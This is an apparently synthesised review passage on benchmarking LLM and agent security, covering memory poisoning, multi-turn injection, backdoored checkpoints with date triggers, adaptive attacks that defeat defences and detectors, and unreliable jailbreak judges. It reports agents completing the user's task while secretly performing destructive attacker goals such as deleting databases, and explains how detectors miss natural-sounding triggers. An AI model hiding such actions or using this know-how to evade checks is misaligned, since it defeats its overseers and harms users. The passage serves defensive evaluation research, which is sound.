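Because both agents used the same model, the difference between them must come from the surrounding software. HERMES saves information more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model triggers a search. A benchmark result therefore applies to a model inside a particular agent program. Dash and colleagues argue that the permissive design also helps with long tasks, but MPBench does not measure that benefit, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

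The "used" figures need some caution because they count a harmful sentence and a harmful tool call alike, and they include any cases where the agent would have behaved the same way with a clean memory. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers also gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted, so the rates may differ when an agent fetches the text itself.

Dash and colleagues then ran four prompt-injection detectors on the planted texts. Some attacks contain signs a detector could recognise, such as commands or repetition, while others look like ordinary facts or records.

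| Detector | Attacks with visible signs caught | Attacks without visible signs caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.8% | 43.3% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.5% | 42.3% | 2.7% |

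No version caught even half of the attacks without visible signs. Retraining on memory poisoning more than doubled PIGuard's catch rate on the less visible attacks and greatly reduced CommandSans's false alarms. Dash and colleagues conclude that this retraining doesn't meaningfully help, which is true of PromptArmor but not of these two. However, retraining also increased PIGuard's false alarms, from one every three days to about five a day for an agent that reads 100 harmless documents a day.

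They argue that defences should instead act when the agent writes to memory. For example, the agent could record where each entry came from and refuse to treat text from a web page as the user's wishes. This is sensible, since a false "preference" can be impossible to recognise from its wording alone, but they did not test these defences.

### Attacks spread over many turns

MPBench plants its text in a single session. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attackers who keep trying, with 644 cases in 28 environments. An LLM plays the attacker and adapts its text to the agent's responses. The maximum number of turns is between 5 and 20, depending on the attack.

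In two of the five attacks, the user is the attacker and either persuades the agent to do a harmful task or leads it through harmless-looking tool calls that together carry one out. The other three work through content that the agent reads. Objective drifting gradually changes the agent's goal, task injection adds a harmful task to the one the user requested, and memory poisoning plants entries in the agent's memory for later use.

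Injection attacks succeeded more often against most models when spread over several turns. One-shot injection succeeded in 62.5% of cases on GPT-4o and 2.1% on GPT-5.1, while task injection over several turns succeeded in 79.9% and 21.5%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted both completely, but memory poisoning succeeded against it in 38.8% of cases. Claude might have carried out some of those tasks anyway, because the researchers checked only that GPT-5.1, not every tested model, refused the harmful tasks. Even so, resisting both injection attacks clearly didn't protect Claude from memory poisoning.

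The average attack success rate across the five attacks ranged from 28.9% for Claude to 81.5% for Qwen-3. The preprint reports an average of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the model's five rates average 60.2%. The table's other five averages are correct.

Jiang and colleagues tried two defences against the attacks that use planted content. One repeats the user's request at every turn, and the other uses a small classifier to look for malicious instructions in what the tools return. These are the average ASRs over the six models:

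| Attack | No defence | Request repeated | Instruction detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective drifting | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 51% | 32% | 38% |

They conclude that defences against one-shot attacks are hard to adapt to long ones. This seems too broad for the detector, which removed about three quarters of the successful attacks in objective drifting and task injection, but only a quarter in memory poisoning. The weaker result on memory poisoning is consistent with the MPBench results. However, the comparison covers only the attack success rate, so a detector that blocked every web page would have scored best.

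Other researchers are also working on agents' memory, as in *MemPoison* (2026) and the benchmark *MemoryDojo* (2026).

### When the agent does its job and the attacker's

An attack can succeed without interrupting the user's task. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that records every plan, retrieved memory and tool result, so that a tester can see where a trigger entered and what it changed. The paper tests seven attacks, two on planning, three on memory and two on tools, against agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web or drive.

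In the coding tasks, one memory attack on GPT-4o mini had an ASR of 98.0%. Accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 59.0% without an attack. Since the ASR and the accuracy under attack add up to 154.7%, the agent must have both completed the user's task and carried out the attacker's goal, a destructive operation such as deleting a database, in at least 54.7% of the runs. A test that checked only whether the code worked would have counted those runs as successes.

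In their abstract, Feng and colleagues report that triggers persisted most often in attacks on memory (78.0% with GPT models), followed by tools (60.3%) and planning (43.6%). Averaging the individual attack success rates reproduces all three figures, so they don't measure how often a trigger survived into a later step or a new session. They also leave out the web tasks, where none of the six attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time.

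Feng and colleagues conclude that vulnerability depends more on the stage under attack than on the task. One of their tool attacks is a clear exception, with an average ASR of 4% for coding and 72% for driving on the two GPT models. With so few attacks per stage, the effect of the stage is hard to separate from the strength of the particular attacks.

Six of the seven attacks also ran on closed models, whose weights the researchers could not have changed. This may explain why a signal borrowed from CleanGen did poorly. Feng and colleagues checked whether the model gave the attacker's words unusual probabilities, and found only small and inconsistent differences. CleanGen relies on a backdoored model and a clean one giving different outputs, but if the hostile text is in the agent's memory, a clean model given that text may well produce the same output.

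### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Agent benchmarks that don't alter the model's weights miss supply-chain attacks in which the model is compromised before anyone gives it tools. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, where an attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. A team might tune its agent on a public dataset or download a finished checkpoint, then let the agent run commands with the team's permissions. The supply chain also includes the agent's software packages and prompt templates (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026), so a clean model is not enough to make the agent safe.

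An attacker with access to the stored weights may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes separate research in which editing fewer than ten neurons put a backdoor in a capable agent. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, and the trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

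A defender who has the original weights can compare them with the suspect checkpoint. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while this kind of edit makes large changes in a few places. Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for these audits. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't prove the method would work against an attacker who tries to evade it. Both points are fair. The false-alarm rate matters especially because, when few checkpoints have backdoors, even a low rate can make most alarms false.

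An agent benchmark should include compromised checkpoints and vary the agent's surroundings as well as its prompts. For example, moving the test machine's clock forward could reveal a date trigger that hostile prompts alone would not activate.

Microsoft also recommends giving agents few permissions, running their code in isolated sandboxes and requiring a person to approve risky tool calls. These controls can limit the damage however the attack got in, but a test that examines only the model's output can't measure how well they work.

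### Scoring actions and persistence

If an attack makes an agent try to delete a customer database and a permission rule blocks the deletion, the attack has succeeded against the model but not against the system. A benchmark has to record both results and any effects of the attack that remain afterwards.

| Outcome | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent issues the harmful tool call |
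| Blocked | A rule, a sandbox or a person stops the call |
| Executed | The call changes something in the test environment |
| Persisting | A new session, begun with an ordinary request, leads to the harmful action again |

An attack can have several of these outcomes. For example, an attack whose action is blocked still persists if the planted entry stays in memory and the agent tries the action again the next day.

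For memory poisoning, the chance of harm in one later session is

$$\Pr(\text{stored})\times\Pr(\text{recalled}\mid\text{stored})\times\Pr(\text{proposed}\mid\text{recalled})\times\Pr(\text{executed}\mid\text{proposed}).$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the agent stores 600 poisoned entries, recalls 300, proposes 120 harmful actions and executes 30. A permission rule that stops half of those 30 actions leaves 15. A memory filter that keeps out half of the entries also leaves 15, if the other rates stay the same. But the permission rule leaves 600 poisoned entries in memory and the filter leaves only 300, so the two defences won't perform equally well over time.

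Repeated sessions can make a small risk large. On OpenClaw, 13.8% of the stored conditional instructions influenced the next session. If each entry had that chance in each of ten later sessions, independently, the share that had an effect at least once would be

$$1-(1-0.138)^{10}\approx77\%.$$

The real share would be lower if some entries worked often and others never did. MPBench can't show whether this happens because it runs only one follow-up session. A persistence test needs several follow-up sessions with ordinary work in between, and the same sessions run with a clean memory for comparison. It should also check what happens after someone deletes the planted entry, because the agent may have copied it into a summary or a skill. Dash and colleagues warn that HERMES may reinforce a harmful step, since it revises its skills after use and treats steps that ran without error as sound.

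Testers should inspect the test environment to see whether an action took place, rather than rely on the agent's own account. They should also record partial harm. AgentLAB counts an attack as successful only if it fully achieves its goal, so an agent that leaked half of a confidential file might count as having resisted.

If an agent never proposes the harmful action, the tester still needs to know whether it refused or was unable to carry out the attack. In ASB's direct injections, Mixtral-8x7B used the attacker's tools in 25.9% of cases and refused in 9.6%. It did neither in the other 65% or so, and since it couldn't complete any ordinary task, it probably failed at many of the attacker's tasks too. Switching such an agent to a more capable model could make it less safe, even if nothing else changed.

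The tester should also run ordinary tasks under the same controls and count how many legitimate actions the controls block, because a sandbox that refuses every tool call would stop attacks that use tools but also prevent the agent from doing its work. If the defence relies on human approval, the benchmark should report how many approvals each task requires, because someone who must approve fifty commands an hour may stop reading them.

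## Why can a defence pass a benchmark and still fail?

Most benchmarks run a fixed list of attacks that existed before the defence did. A real attacker can read about the defence first and design an attack to get round it. If $s(a,D)$ is the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$, a fixed test on a list $L$ measures the first quantity below, but the attacker cares about the second:

$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{a\in L}s(a,D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{a\in B(D)}s(a,D).$$

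Here $B(D)$ is the set of all attacks that someone who knows the defence could build with the available time, money and access. Nobody can search the whole set, so even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on the maximum. A low result may mean that the defence is strong or that the tester failed to find a stronger attack.

### How re-testing changed the results

The clearest comparisons come from defences against prompt injection. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) re-tested StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. Their developers had reported almost complete protection but had relied mainly on one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase.

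Jia and colleagues used many different instructions from two benchmarks, one with seven language tasks and the other with multiple-choice questions. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the model does the attacker's task. In the re-test columns, the first figure is for the language tasks and the second for the multiple-choice questions.

| Defence | Developers' result, optimised attack | Re-test, hand-written attack | Re-test, optimised attack | Re-test, optimised attack adapted to the defence |
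|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.52, 0.46 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.04 | 0.03, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.88 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0 | 0.06, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.72 | 0.46, 0.88 |

Most of the change came before anyone adapted the attack to the defence. StruQ's score rose from 0.04 to at least 0.80 when it was tested with an existing type of attack and a wider range of instructions, although one team may also have optimised its attack more than the other. Adapting the hand-written attack hardly helped, and against SecAlign the scores fell slightly. Knowing the defence doesn't guarantee a better attack, so a tester should try several attacks and report the strongest.

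The optimised attacks ran on only 50 language tasks and 25 multiple-choice questions, so SecAlign's rise from 0.72 to 0.88 amounts to four more questions. Some of the low scores may also be coincidences, because a model that ignored the attacker's multiple-choice question but got its own question wrong could give the letter the attacker wanted.

A third defence, Instruction Hierarchy, trains a model to give some sources of instructions priority over others. OpenAI had deployed it in GPT-4o mini, but the hand-written attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 against that model. The model scored 0.71 and 0.73 on ordinary tasks, so it performed the attacker's tasks about as well as the user's.

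The StruQ and SecAlign papers also reported no loss of utility, because their defended and undefended models did about equally well against an older model. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the undefended one, StruQ's answers won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign's 36.4%.

Detectors had similar problems. Attention Tracker had an AUROC of 100% on both benchmarks, but missed 69% of the attacks on the multiple-choice questions because its alarm threshold was set incorrectly. On the language tasks, it caught every hand-written attack but missed 96% of the adaptive ones.

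*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the results show what is possible rather than what a typical attacker would achieve.

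### Adapting to a backdoor defence

According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier studies had found the same pattern in defences against backdoors and poisoning. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) gives an example from its own defence, BEAT, which checks whether a user's prompt stops the model from refusing a harmful test question, called a probe. When the attacker knew the probe and had trained the backdoor so that the model would still refuse it, BEAT's AUROC fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

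BEAT's developers call this attack unrealistic because there are endless possible probes and an attacker can't know which one a defender will use. This is fair if defenders choose new probes in secret, but not if they all copy the same published one. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works but not its secret key. By that standard, a tester should let the attacker practise on many sample probes, then draw a new one for the test.

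An attacker can sometimes evade a defence without knowing what it is. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), GPT-4 reliably detected prompts with traditional triggers, but its detection rate fell to 5–8% for triggers that an LLM agent had written to sound natural. A benchmark that used only odd words and fixed phrases as triggers would have greatly overstated the protection. Yan and colleagues likewise evaded detectors just by changing how intensively they trained the backdoor.

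A poisoner adapts more slowly than a prompt attacker, who can try again within seconds. The poisoner may have to publish the material before the developer has chosen a filter, but can still practise by running a published filter on a small model. An adaptive poisoning test should therefore limit the number of practice training runs, just as a prompt test limits the number of attempts.

### Is security harder to test for LLMs than for classifiers?

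*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that security problems for LLMs are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for classifiers. In a typical older problem, an attacker could change each pixel of an image by at most 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the classifier mislabelled it. Researchers could search automatically for the worst change within that limit. With an LLM, the attacker can write almost anything, and people may disagree about whether the model's answer is harmful.

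Some backdoors are easier to test for than others. If a backdoor makes an agent run a particular command, a program can check for the command. But if it makes a model favour one brand of printer, no single answer is wrong, so the tester has to compare many answers with those of a clean model. A benchmark that tests only easily checked behaviours can make a defence look more general than it is. Li and colleagues warn that good results on forced refusal don't imply general robustness. In BackdoorLLM, the defence CROW nearly eliminated forced refusal but did nothing against jailbreaking.

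Poisoning is easier to define in one respect, because the tester can limit the attacker to, say, 250 documents, which serves the same purpose as the limit on pixels. But finding the best 250 is much harder, because testing each candidate set requires a training run and later training may overwrite the poison. Rando and colleagues say there is no longer a good notion of what makes poison effective, or a way to optimise it.

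They also argue that rigorous experiments on leading models are infeasible, because one training run can cost millions of dollars and the tester needs clean models for comparison. Souly and colleagues later trained 72 models from scratch, which weakens this claim for small models but not for the larger ones that most people use.

### What fixed tests are still good for

A fixed test can quickly show that a defence is insecure, but it can't prove that a defence is secure. For example, GPT-4o mini failed against a hand-written attack that was already public, so there was little need to design a new one.

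Fixed tests also let researchers compare defences. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results don't rank the 12 defences, because they didn't test them all with the same attacks and benchmarks. Despite their criticisms, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, because researchers can then measure progress and build on each other's results. They add that even the narrow image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, so defining a problem well doesn't guarantee a solution.

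A fixed test ranks defences only against the attacks it includes. StruQ did slightly better than SecAlign against the hand-written attack on both benchmarks, but clearly worse against the optimised attack on the language tasks. Someone who tested only the hand-written attack would have chosen StruQ, the weaker defence against the optimised one.

### Attacks that work only in combination

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, found that a backdoor can defeat defences that stop ordinary prompt injections. To see why separate tests would miss this, suppose that a defence allows the following success rates:

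| Model | Injected instruction without the trigger | Injected instruction with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 2% |
| Backdoored | 2% | 98% |

A prompt-injection benchmark normally uses a clean model and no trigger, so it measures only the 2% in the top left. A backdoor benchmark uses a backdoored model and the trigger, but usually with an ordinary request and no injected instruction. If the backdoor only affects which instructions the model obeys, nothing harmful happens in that test either. The contribution of the combination is

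$$98-2-2+2=96\text{ percentage points},$$

and a tester can calculate it only by measuring all four cases.

The tester should plant the backdoor before applying the defence against injections, because a company that downloads a compromised model would be adding its defence to a model that already has a backdoor. Agent Security Bench's mixed attack doesn't cover this case because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

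Testing every combination of ten injections, ten backdoors and five defences would take 500 runs, before any repeats. It makes sense to start with pairs of attacks in which one supplies something the other lacks, such as a false document and a backdoor that makes the model trust the document's source.

### When the judge is wrong

Checking for a command is easy, but deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers often leave this to another model. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task flagged 97.4% of the answers that the labellers considered harmful (its recall), and 83.5% of its flags were correct (its precision). Three general LLMs had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%.

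The same defence could look poor or excellent depending on the judge, because the reported ASR equals the true ASR multiplied by the judge's recall and divided by its precision. If 40% of answers were harmful and these precision and recall rates held, the classifier would report an ASR of about 47%, and the LLM with the lowest recall would report about 3%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. On the outputs of adversarial attacks, its LLM judges substantially overstated the ASR and were on average only slightly better than a coin toss. Testers therefore can't assume that judges always err in the same direction, and have to check them on answers from their own experiment.

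*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends correcting the ASR for the judge's precision. That isn't enough when recall is low, because multiplying a reported 3% by the precision would make it even smaller. Precision also changes with the number of harmful answers. A better correction uses $h$, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and $f$, the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags:

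$$\text{reported ASR}=h\times\text{true ASR}+f\times(1-\text{true ASR}),$$

$$\text{true ASR}=\frac{\text{reported ASR}-f}{h-f}.$$

If $h$ is 90% and $f$ is 10%, a perfect defence would still have a measured ASR of 10%, and a true ASR of 80% would be measured as 74%. If the judge does little better than chance, $h-f$ is close to zero, so the correction turns small measurement errors into large ones.

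The judge's errors shrink the measured added effect of a trigger by the factor $h-f$. If the error rates stay the same, this factor cancels out of the share of the effect that a defence removes. But a defence that makes answers incoherent could confuse the judge and change those rates, so people should label samples from before and after the defence, with and without the trigger.

Rando and colleagues also point out that an attack may fool the judge as well as the model, and that a defence may contain a filter similar to the judge. In the extreme case, the defence uses the judge itself to block harmful answers and gets a perfect score by definition. Nasr and colleagues checked all of their attacks by hand rather than relying on automatic scores alone.

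### How many test prompts are enough?

Testing on a small number of prompts leaves results uncertain, even with a perfect judge. BackdoorLLM's appendix lists 120 test prompts for jailbreaking, but many of the published results don't fit that number. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, all five success rates with the trigger are multiples of 1/99 (87, 81, 82, 83 and 84 successes), so the benchmark probably scored 99 prompts for this model.

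For a measured rate $p$ on $n$ independent prompts, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With an ASR of 85% and 99 prompts, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{99}}\approx0.07,$$

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 92%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,200 prompts. Of the defences in BackdoorLLM, only CleanGen changed the jailbreaking rate by more than this margin.

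The baselines for the original Llama-2 models look even less certain. Their rates without a trigger, 21.05% and 10.53%, match 4/19 and 2/19. If there were only 19 prompts, the two models' counts differ by only two answers, and a 95% interval suited to small samples runs from about 9% to 43% for the first model and from 3% to 31% for the second.

Comparing defences on the same prompts reduces uncertainty, because the tester can look at the prompts where the defences' results differ. A benchmark should therefore publish the result for every prompt. These intervals still account only for the choice of prompts, not for the large differences Hu and colleagues found between training runs.

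### Open and sealed tests

If a benchmark's data and code are public, other researchers can reproduce its results and find its mistakes. Kumar and Sahaym could trace the copied questions in PoisonedRAG's planted texts because the code was public. A flaw like that might go unnoticed for years if the data and code were private.

Developers can tune a defence to an open test, even without meaning to. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a useless defence on 99 prompts, and the true attack success rate (ASR) is always 85%. If the errors are independent, the best version will have a measured ASR of about 78% on average, just by luck. On new prompts, that version's ASR would average 85% again.

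A sealed test supplies those new prompts, or new models, as the TrojAI programme did. It has to limit how often developers can submit, because they can also tune a defence to repeated scores. The organisers can use both kinds of test in the following order:

1. They publish a development set with attacks, clean controls, scoring code and a sample of human-labelled answers. Developers can use it as often as they like.
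2. Each developer submits a final version of the defence, with its settings and a description of anything that must stay secret.
3. The organisers run it once on a sealed set. Part of this set uses the same attack methods as the public set, and part uses new ones. If the defence does worse on new examples of familiar attacks, it may be overfitted to the public set. A further drop on the new methods suggests that it doesn't generalise.
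4. A separate team reads the defence's code and attacks it within a fixed budget of training runs, queries and working hours. The team may know the method but not the secret values, which the organisers draw again for the final test. The developer can't change the defence during this round.
5. The organisers publish the fixed and adaptive results separately, with intervals and the attackers' budget. After a set period they release the sealed data, so that others can check the results, and replace it for the next round.

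The adaptive result shows only what one team achieved with one budget, so the sealed result is better suited to ranking defences. Some attack methods may be too dangerous to publish in full, but independent reviewers could inspect them privately.

Sealing works best if the organisers can run the defence on their own computers. If it runs only on a company's servers, the company sees every test prompt and could train on them. It might also change the system without notice, which would make the result hard to reproduce. The organisers would then have to treat the prompts as public after one use and record the date and system version for each test.

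## What would a benchmark covering all these attacks have to contain?

No single benchmark appears to cover data poisoning, backdoors and misinformation attacks together. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of attacks and defences. The revised version, whose literature search ran to May 2026, still calls the lack of a standard, comprehensive framework a critical gap. Studies use different datasets, attacks, measures and models, so nobody can tell how, for example, cleaning the training data compares with adversarial training under identical conditions.

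Several benchmarks from 2026 fill parts of the gap. One of them, *PoisonForge* (2026), poisons the data for instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The poison targets one kind of task, and the benchmark measures how well it works there and how much it affects harmless requests. The table compares *PoisonForge* with the main benchmarks from earlier sections. "None" marks an empty cell.

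| Benchmark | Attacks | Where the attack enters | Defences tested | Utility measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonBench | Poisoned preferences with a trigger | Preference learning | None | Helpfulness, for one of its two attacks |
| *PoisonForge* | Poison aimed at one task | Instruction tuning | None, according to Hughes and colleagues | Leakage into harmless requests |
| BackdoorLLM | Backdoors | Fine-tuning, finished model, prompt | 7, against poisoned-data attacks only | Perplexity |
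| ELBA-Bench | Backdoors | Fine-tuning, prompt | None | Accuracy on clean inputs |
| TrojAI test models | Backdoors | Training | Participants' detectors | None |
| ToxScreen | Backdoors | Fine-tuning | 4 ways to search for a trigger | Four general tests, without a defence |
| RAG Security Bench | False texts, injected instructions, triggers | Retrieval | 7 | Accuracy |
| RAGuard dataset | Misleading posts | Retrieval | 1 | Accuracy |
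| Agent Security Bench | Prompt injection, memory poisoning, backdoor in the prompt | Prompt, tool output, memory | 11 | Ordinary tasks completed |
| MPBench | Memory poisoning | Memory | 4 detectors | Harmless texts flagged |
| AgentLAB | Attacks over many turns | Prompt, tool output, memory | 2 | None |
| BackdoorAgent | Triggers in plans, memory and tools | Prompt, memory, tool output | 1 detection signal | Task accuracy under attack |

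Hughes and colleagues write that neither *PoisonForge* nor BackdoorLLM evaluates defences. They are wrong about BackdoorLLM, so the entry for PoisonForge is uncertain too.

None of the benchmarks in the table tests a filter on poisoned pretraining data, and none covers false claims that a model learned in training. The evidence on both comes from separate experiments, such as those by Souly and colleagues and by Alber and colleagues. The agent benchmarks also mostly leave out compromised checkpoints.

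Existing benchmarks also leave gaps in subject matter. In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) found almost no benchmarks of poisoning or backdoors for scientific or biomedical work. They propose having teams of AI agents write such tests. This would save labour, but a filter could learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote the tests instead of the attack.

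### What official lists count as poisoning and misinformation

Official lists of threats can be used to check for further gaps. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a top-ten list of risks for LLM applications. In the 2025 edition, the entry "Data and Model Poisoning" covers backdoors and tampering with pretraining data, fine-tuning data or the vectors used for retrieval. A separate entry, "Misinformation", covers false but credible output from the model and lists hallucination, in which a model makes something up, as a major cause.

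NIST's taxonomy classifies poisoned training data and tampered models as supply-chain attacks, and discusses poisoned retrieval databases under indirect prompt injection. It has no separate class for misinformation. A planted false answer falls under integrity violations, one of the attacker's possible goals.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) arranges the risks differently, placing misinformation among those of retrieval and memory. Chen and colleagues list hallucination as a risk but do not list misinformation attacks.

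These differences matter when a benchmark claims to cover a list. A developer could claim to cover OWASP's misinformation category by asking ordinary factual questions and counting the errors, with no attacker involved. Someone who followed NIST's classes could test every entry point without planting a false claim.

A grid would avoid both problems. Its rows would be six places where an attack can enter: pretraining data, fine-tuning data, preference data, a downloaded checkpoint, a retrieval store and an agent's memory. Its columns would be four outcomes an attacker might want: a false claim, a harmful action, broken safety rules, and refusal of ordinary requests. The organisers would test each of the 24 combinations or state that it is out of scope.

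### The four-part proposal

Chen and colleagues propose a framework with four components:

- A suite of threat models covers data poisoning, prompt injection, jailbreaks, hallucination, prompt leakage, bias, adaptive and multi-stage attacks, and attacks on retrieval and agents.
- Each defence gets measures of security (attack success and refusal rates), utility (accuracy on clean inputs) and efficiency (extra computing).
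- A reference set of models ranges from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters and includes Llama, GPT and Claude.
- An automated open-source pipeline runs the tests, so that others can reproduce the results.

Measuring efficiency is a useful addition, because defences differ greatly in how much computation they need. CleanGen runs a second model alongside the first, and RobustRAG calls the model once for each retrieved text. A company that answers millions of questions a day might reject either defence, however well it worked.

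Hallucination and bias fit better among the measures of utility than in the list of threats, because they can occur without an attacker. Misinformation attacks need their own entry in that list, with a score that covers both resisting false evidence and accepting true evidence.

The reference set is also hard to build, because outsiders can't edit the weights of closed models such as GPT or Claude, or give a scanner access to them. They can poison these models only through whatever fine-tuning interface the company offers. A benchmark can use closed models for tests of retrieval, memory and prompts, but it needs models with open weights for tests of pretraining data and checkpoints.

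### What each test should record

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers and recorded 34 traits of their attacks. They recommend that researchers state what they assume the attacker knows. Some papers did not include this, so the reviewers had to infer it from the experiments.

The reviewers' list of traits would be a good start for a reporting standard. It includes the models, datasets and computing resources used, the percentage of data poisoned, and whether the attacker trained the model or only supplied data. It also includes the attack success rate, performance on the ordinary task before and after poisoning, and whether the researchers tested for detection and persistence.

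A benchmark should also report the number of poisoned items, the dataset size, the attack success rate without the trigger, and the number of training runs.

Fendley and colleagues define persistence in a way that suits an automated pipeline. If $M_p$ is the poisoned model and $\delta$ is any change to it, then

$$\text{persistence}_\delta=\text{ASR}\big(\delta(M_p)\big).$$

The change can be a defence or ordinary fine-tuning by a customer unaware of the attack. One pipeline could apply a series of such changes and measure the attack success rate after each. This would fill a gap, as only 35 of the 65 papers examined persistence against defences and only 23 examined persistence through further fine-tuning.

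The review also found that researchers use "stealthiness" to mean different things, including how hard the poison is to detect and how small a share of the data it makes up. A benchmark should report these separately.

A benchmark would also need demanding defences as baselines. The reviewed papers most often tested ONION, which removes words that make a prompt less fluent. Nearly all of the proposed attacks still worked against it, so beating it is little evidence of an attack's strength. Fine-pruning, which combines pruning with further training, and fine-mixing, which blends the poisoned weights with the original ones, would be more demanding. All four papers that tried either one found it effective.

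Almost all the reviewed attacks insert or replace text, and Fendley and colleagues suggest that researchers also study deletion. For example, an attacker might remove every article about a drug's side effects from a dataset. A filter that inspects the remaining documents would find nothing wrong with them, so a test of this attack would need an earlier copy of the dataset for comparison.

### Ready-made models and data

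Users of the benchmark shouldn't have to pretrain anything themselves. Suppose that the organisers pretrain a 4-billion-parameter model without poison and with three different numbers of poisoned documents, and do this three times with different random seeds. Hu and colleagues needed 16 processors for four and a half days, or 72 processor-days, to pretrain a model of that size. The 12 runs would therefore take

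$$12\times72=864\text{ processor-days}.$$

The organisers would pay this cost once, and everyone else could download the checkpoints.

Data filters are harder to test, because each one leaves a different dataset and would normally require a new training run. The ready-made checkpoints could provide an estimate instead. If a filter reduces 2,500 poisoned documents to 240, the tester could look up the ASR of a model trained with 250. This assumes that the remaining documents are, on average, as effective as the removed ones. A filter might remove only the weakest poison, as a filter for chat transcripts would have done in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. The organisers should therefore check the estimates by retraining a model on the output of the most promising filters.

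Retrieval tests need far fewer resources, because one poisoned database can be used to test many systems. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that poisoning also worked on systems that search in several steps, hold conversations, use images or act as agents. The benchmark could test several of these designs with the same planted texts.

Someone might deploy a published backdoored model, by mistake or on purpose, so the benchmark's organisers could use harmless stand-ins, such as a command that writes a marker file instead of deleting a database. But stand-ins can't replace every harmful behaviour. A safety-trained model has no reason to refuse to write a marker file, so this test wouldn't show whether a defence restores refusals. For tests that require harmful behaviour, the organisers could keep the models on their own computers and run submitted defences there.

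The benchmark's own files also need protection. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* warns that benchmarks, and training data offered to improve scores on them, can carry poison. A filter for text with unusually high perplexity caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, where the poisoned text had much lower perplexity than the clean text (AUROCs of 0.098 and 0.084). Flagging low perplexity instead would have given AUROCs of about 0.90 and 0.92 on those two datasets, but only 0.59 on the first. Defenders who don't know whether the poison raises or lowers perplexity can't rely on either rule. Published hashes would at least expose tampering after release.

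### What the defender can see

Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has the training data or a clean copy of the model. This view is reasonable for an auditor who receives an unfamiliar checkpoint, but a company that fine-tunes a well-known base model usually has the original weights. A benchmark should therefore offer several levels of access.

| What the defender has | Defences to test |
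|---|---|
| Prompts and answers only | Prompt filters, output checks |
| Weights, but no training data or clean copy | Trigger searches, pruning, further training |
| Weights and a trusted related model | CleanGen, fine-mixing, comparison of weights |
| Data, before training | Filters, rewriting |
| Retrieval store or agent memory | Filters on stored and retrieved text, records of each item's source |
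| Control of an agent's tools | Sandboxes, permission rules, human approval |

Developers would state the lowest level at which their defence works, and the organisers would compare defences at the same level. They should also state whether the defender knows the attacker's goal, because some defences, such as the dummy-backdoor repair, depend on that knowledge.

### Clean controls and current models

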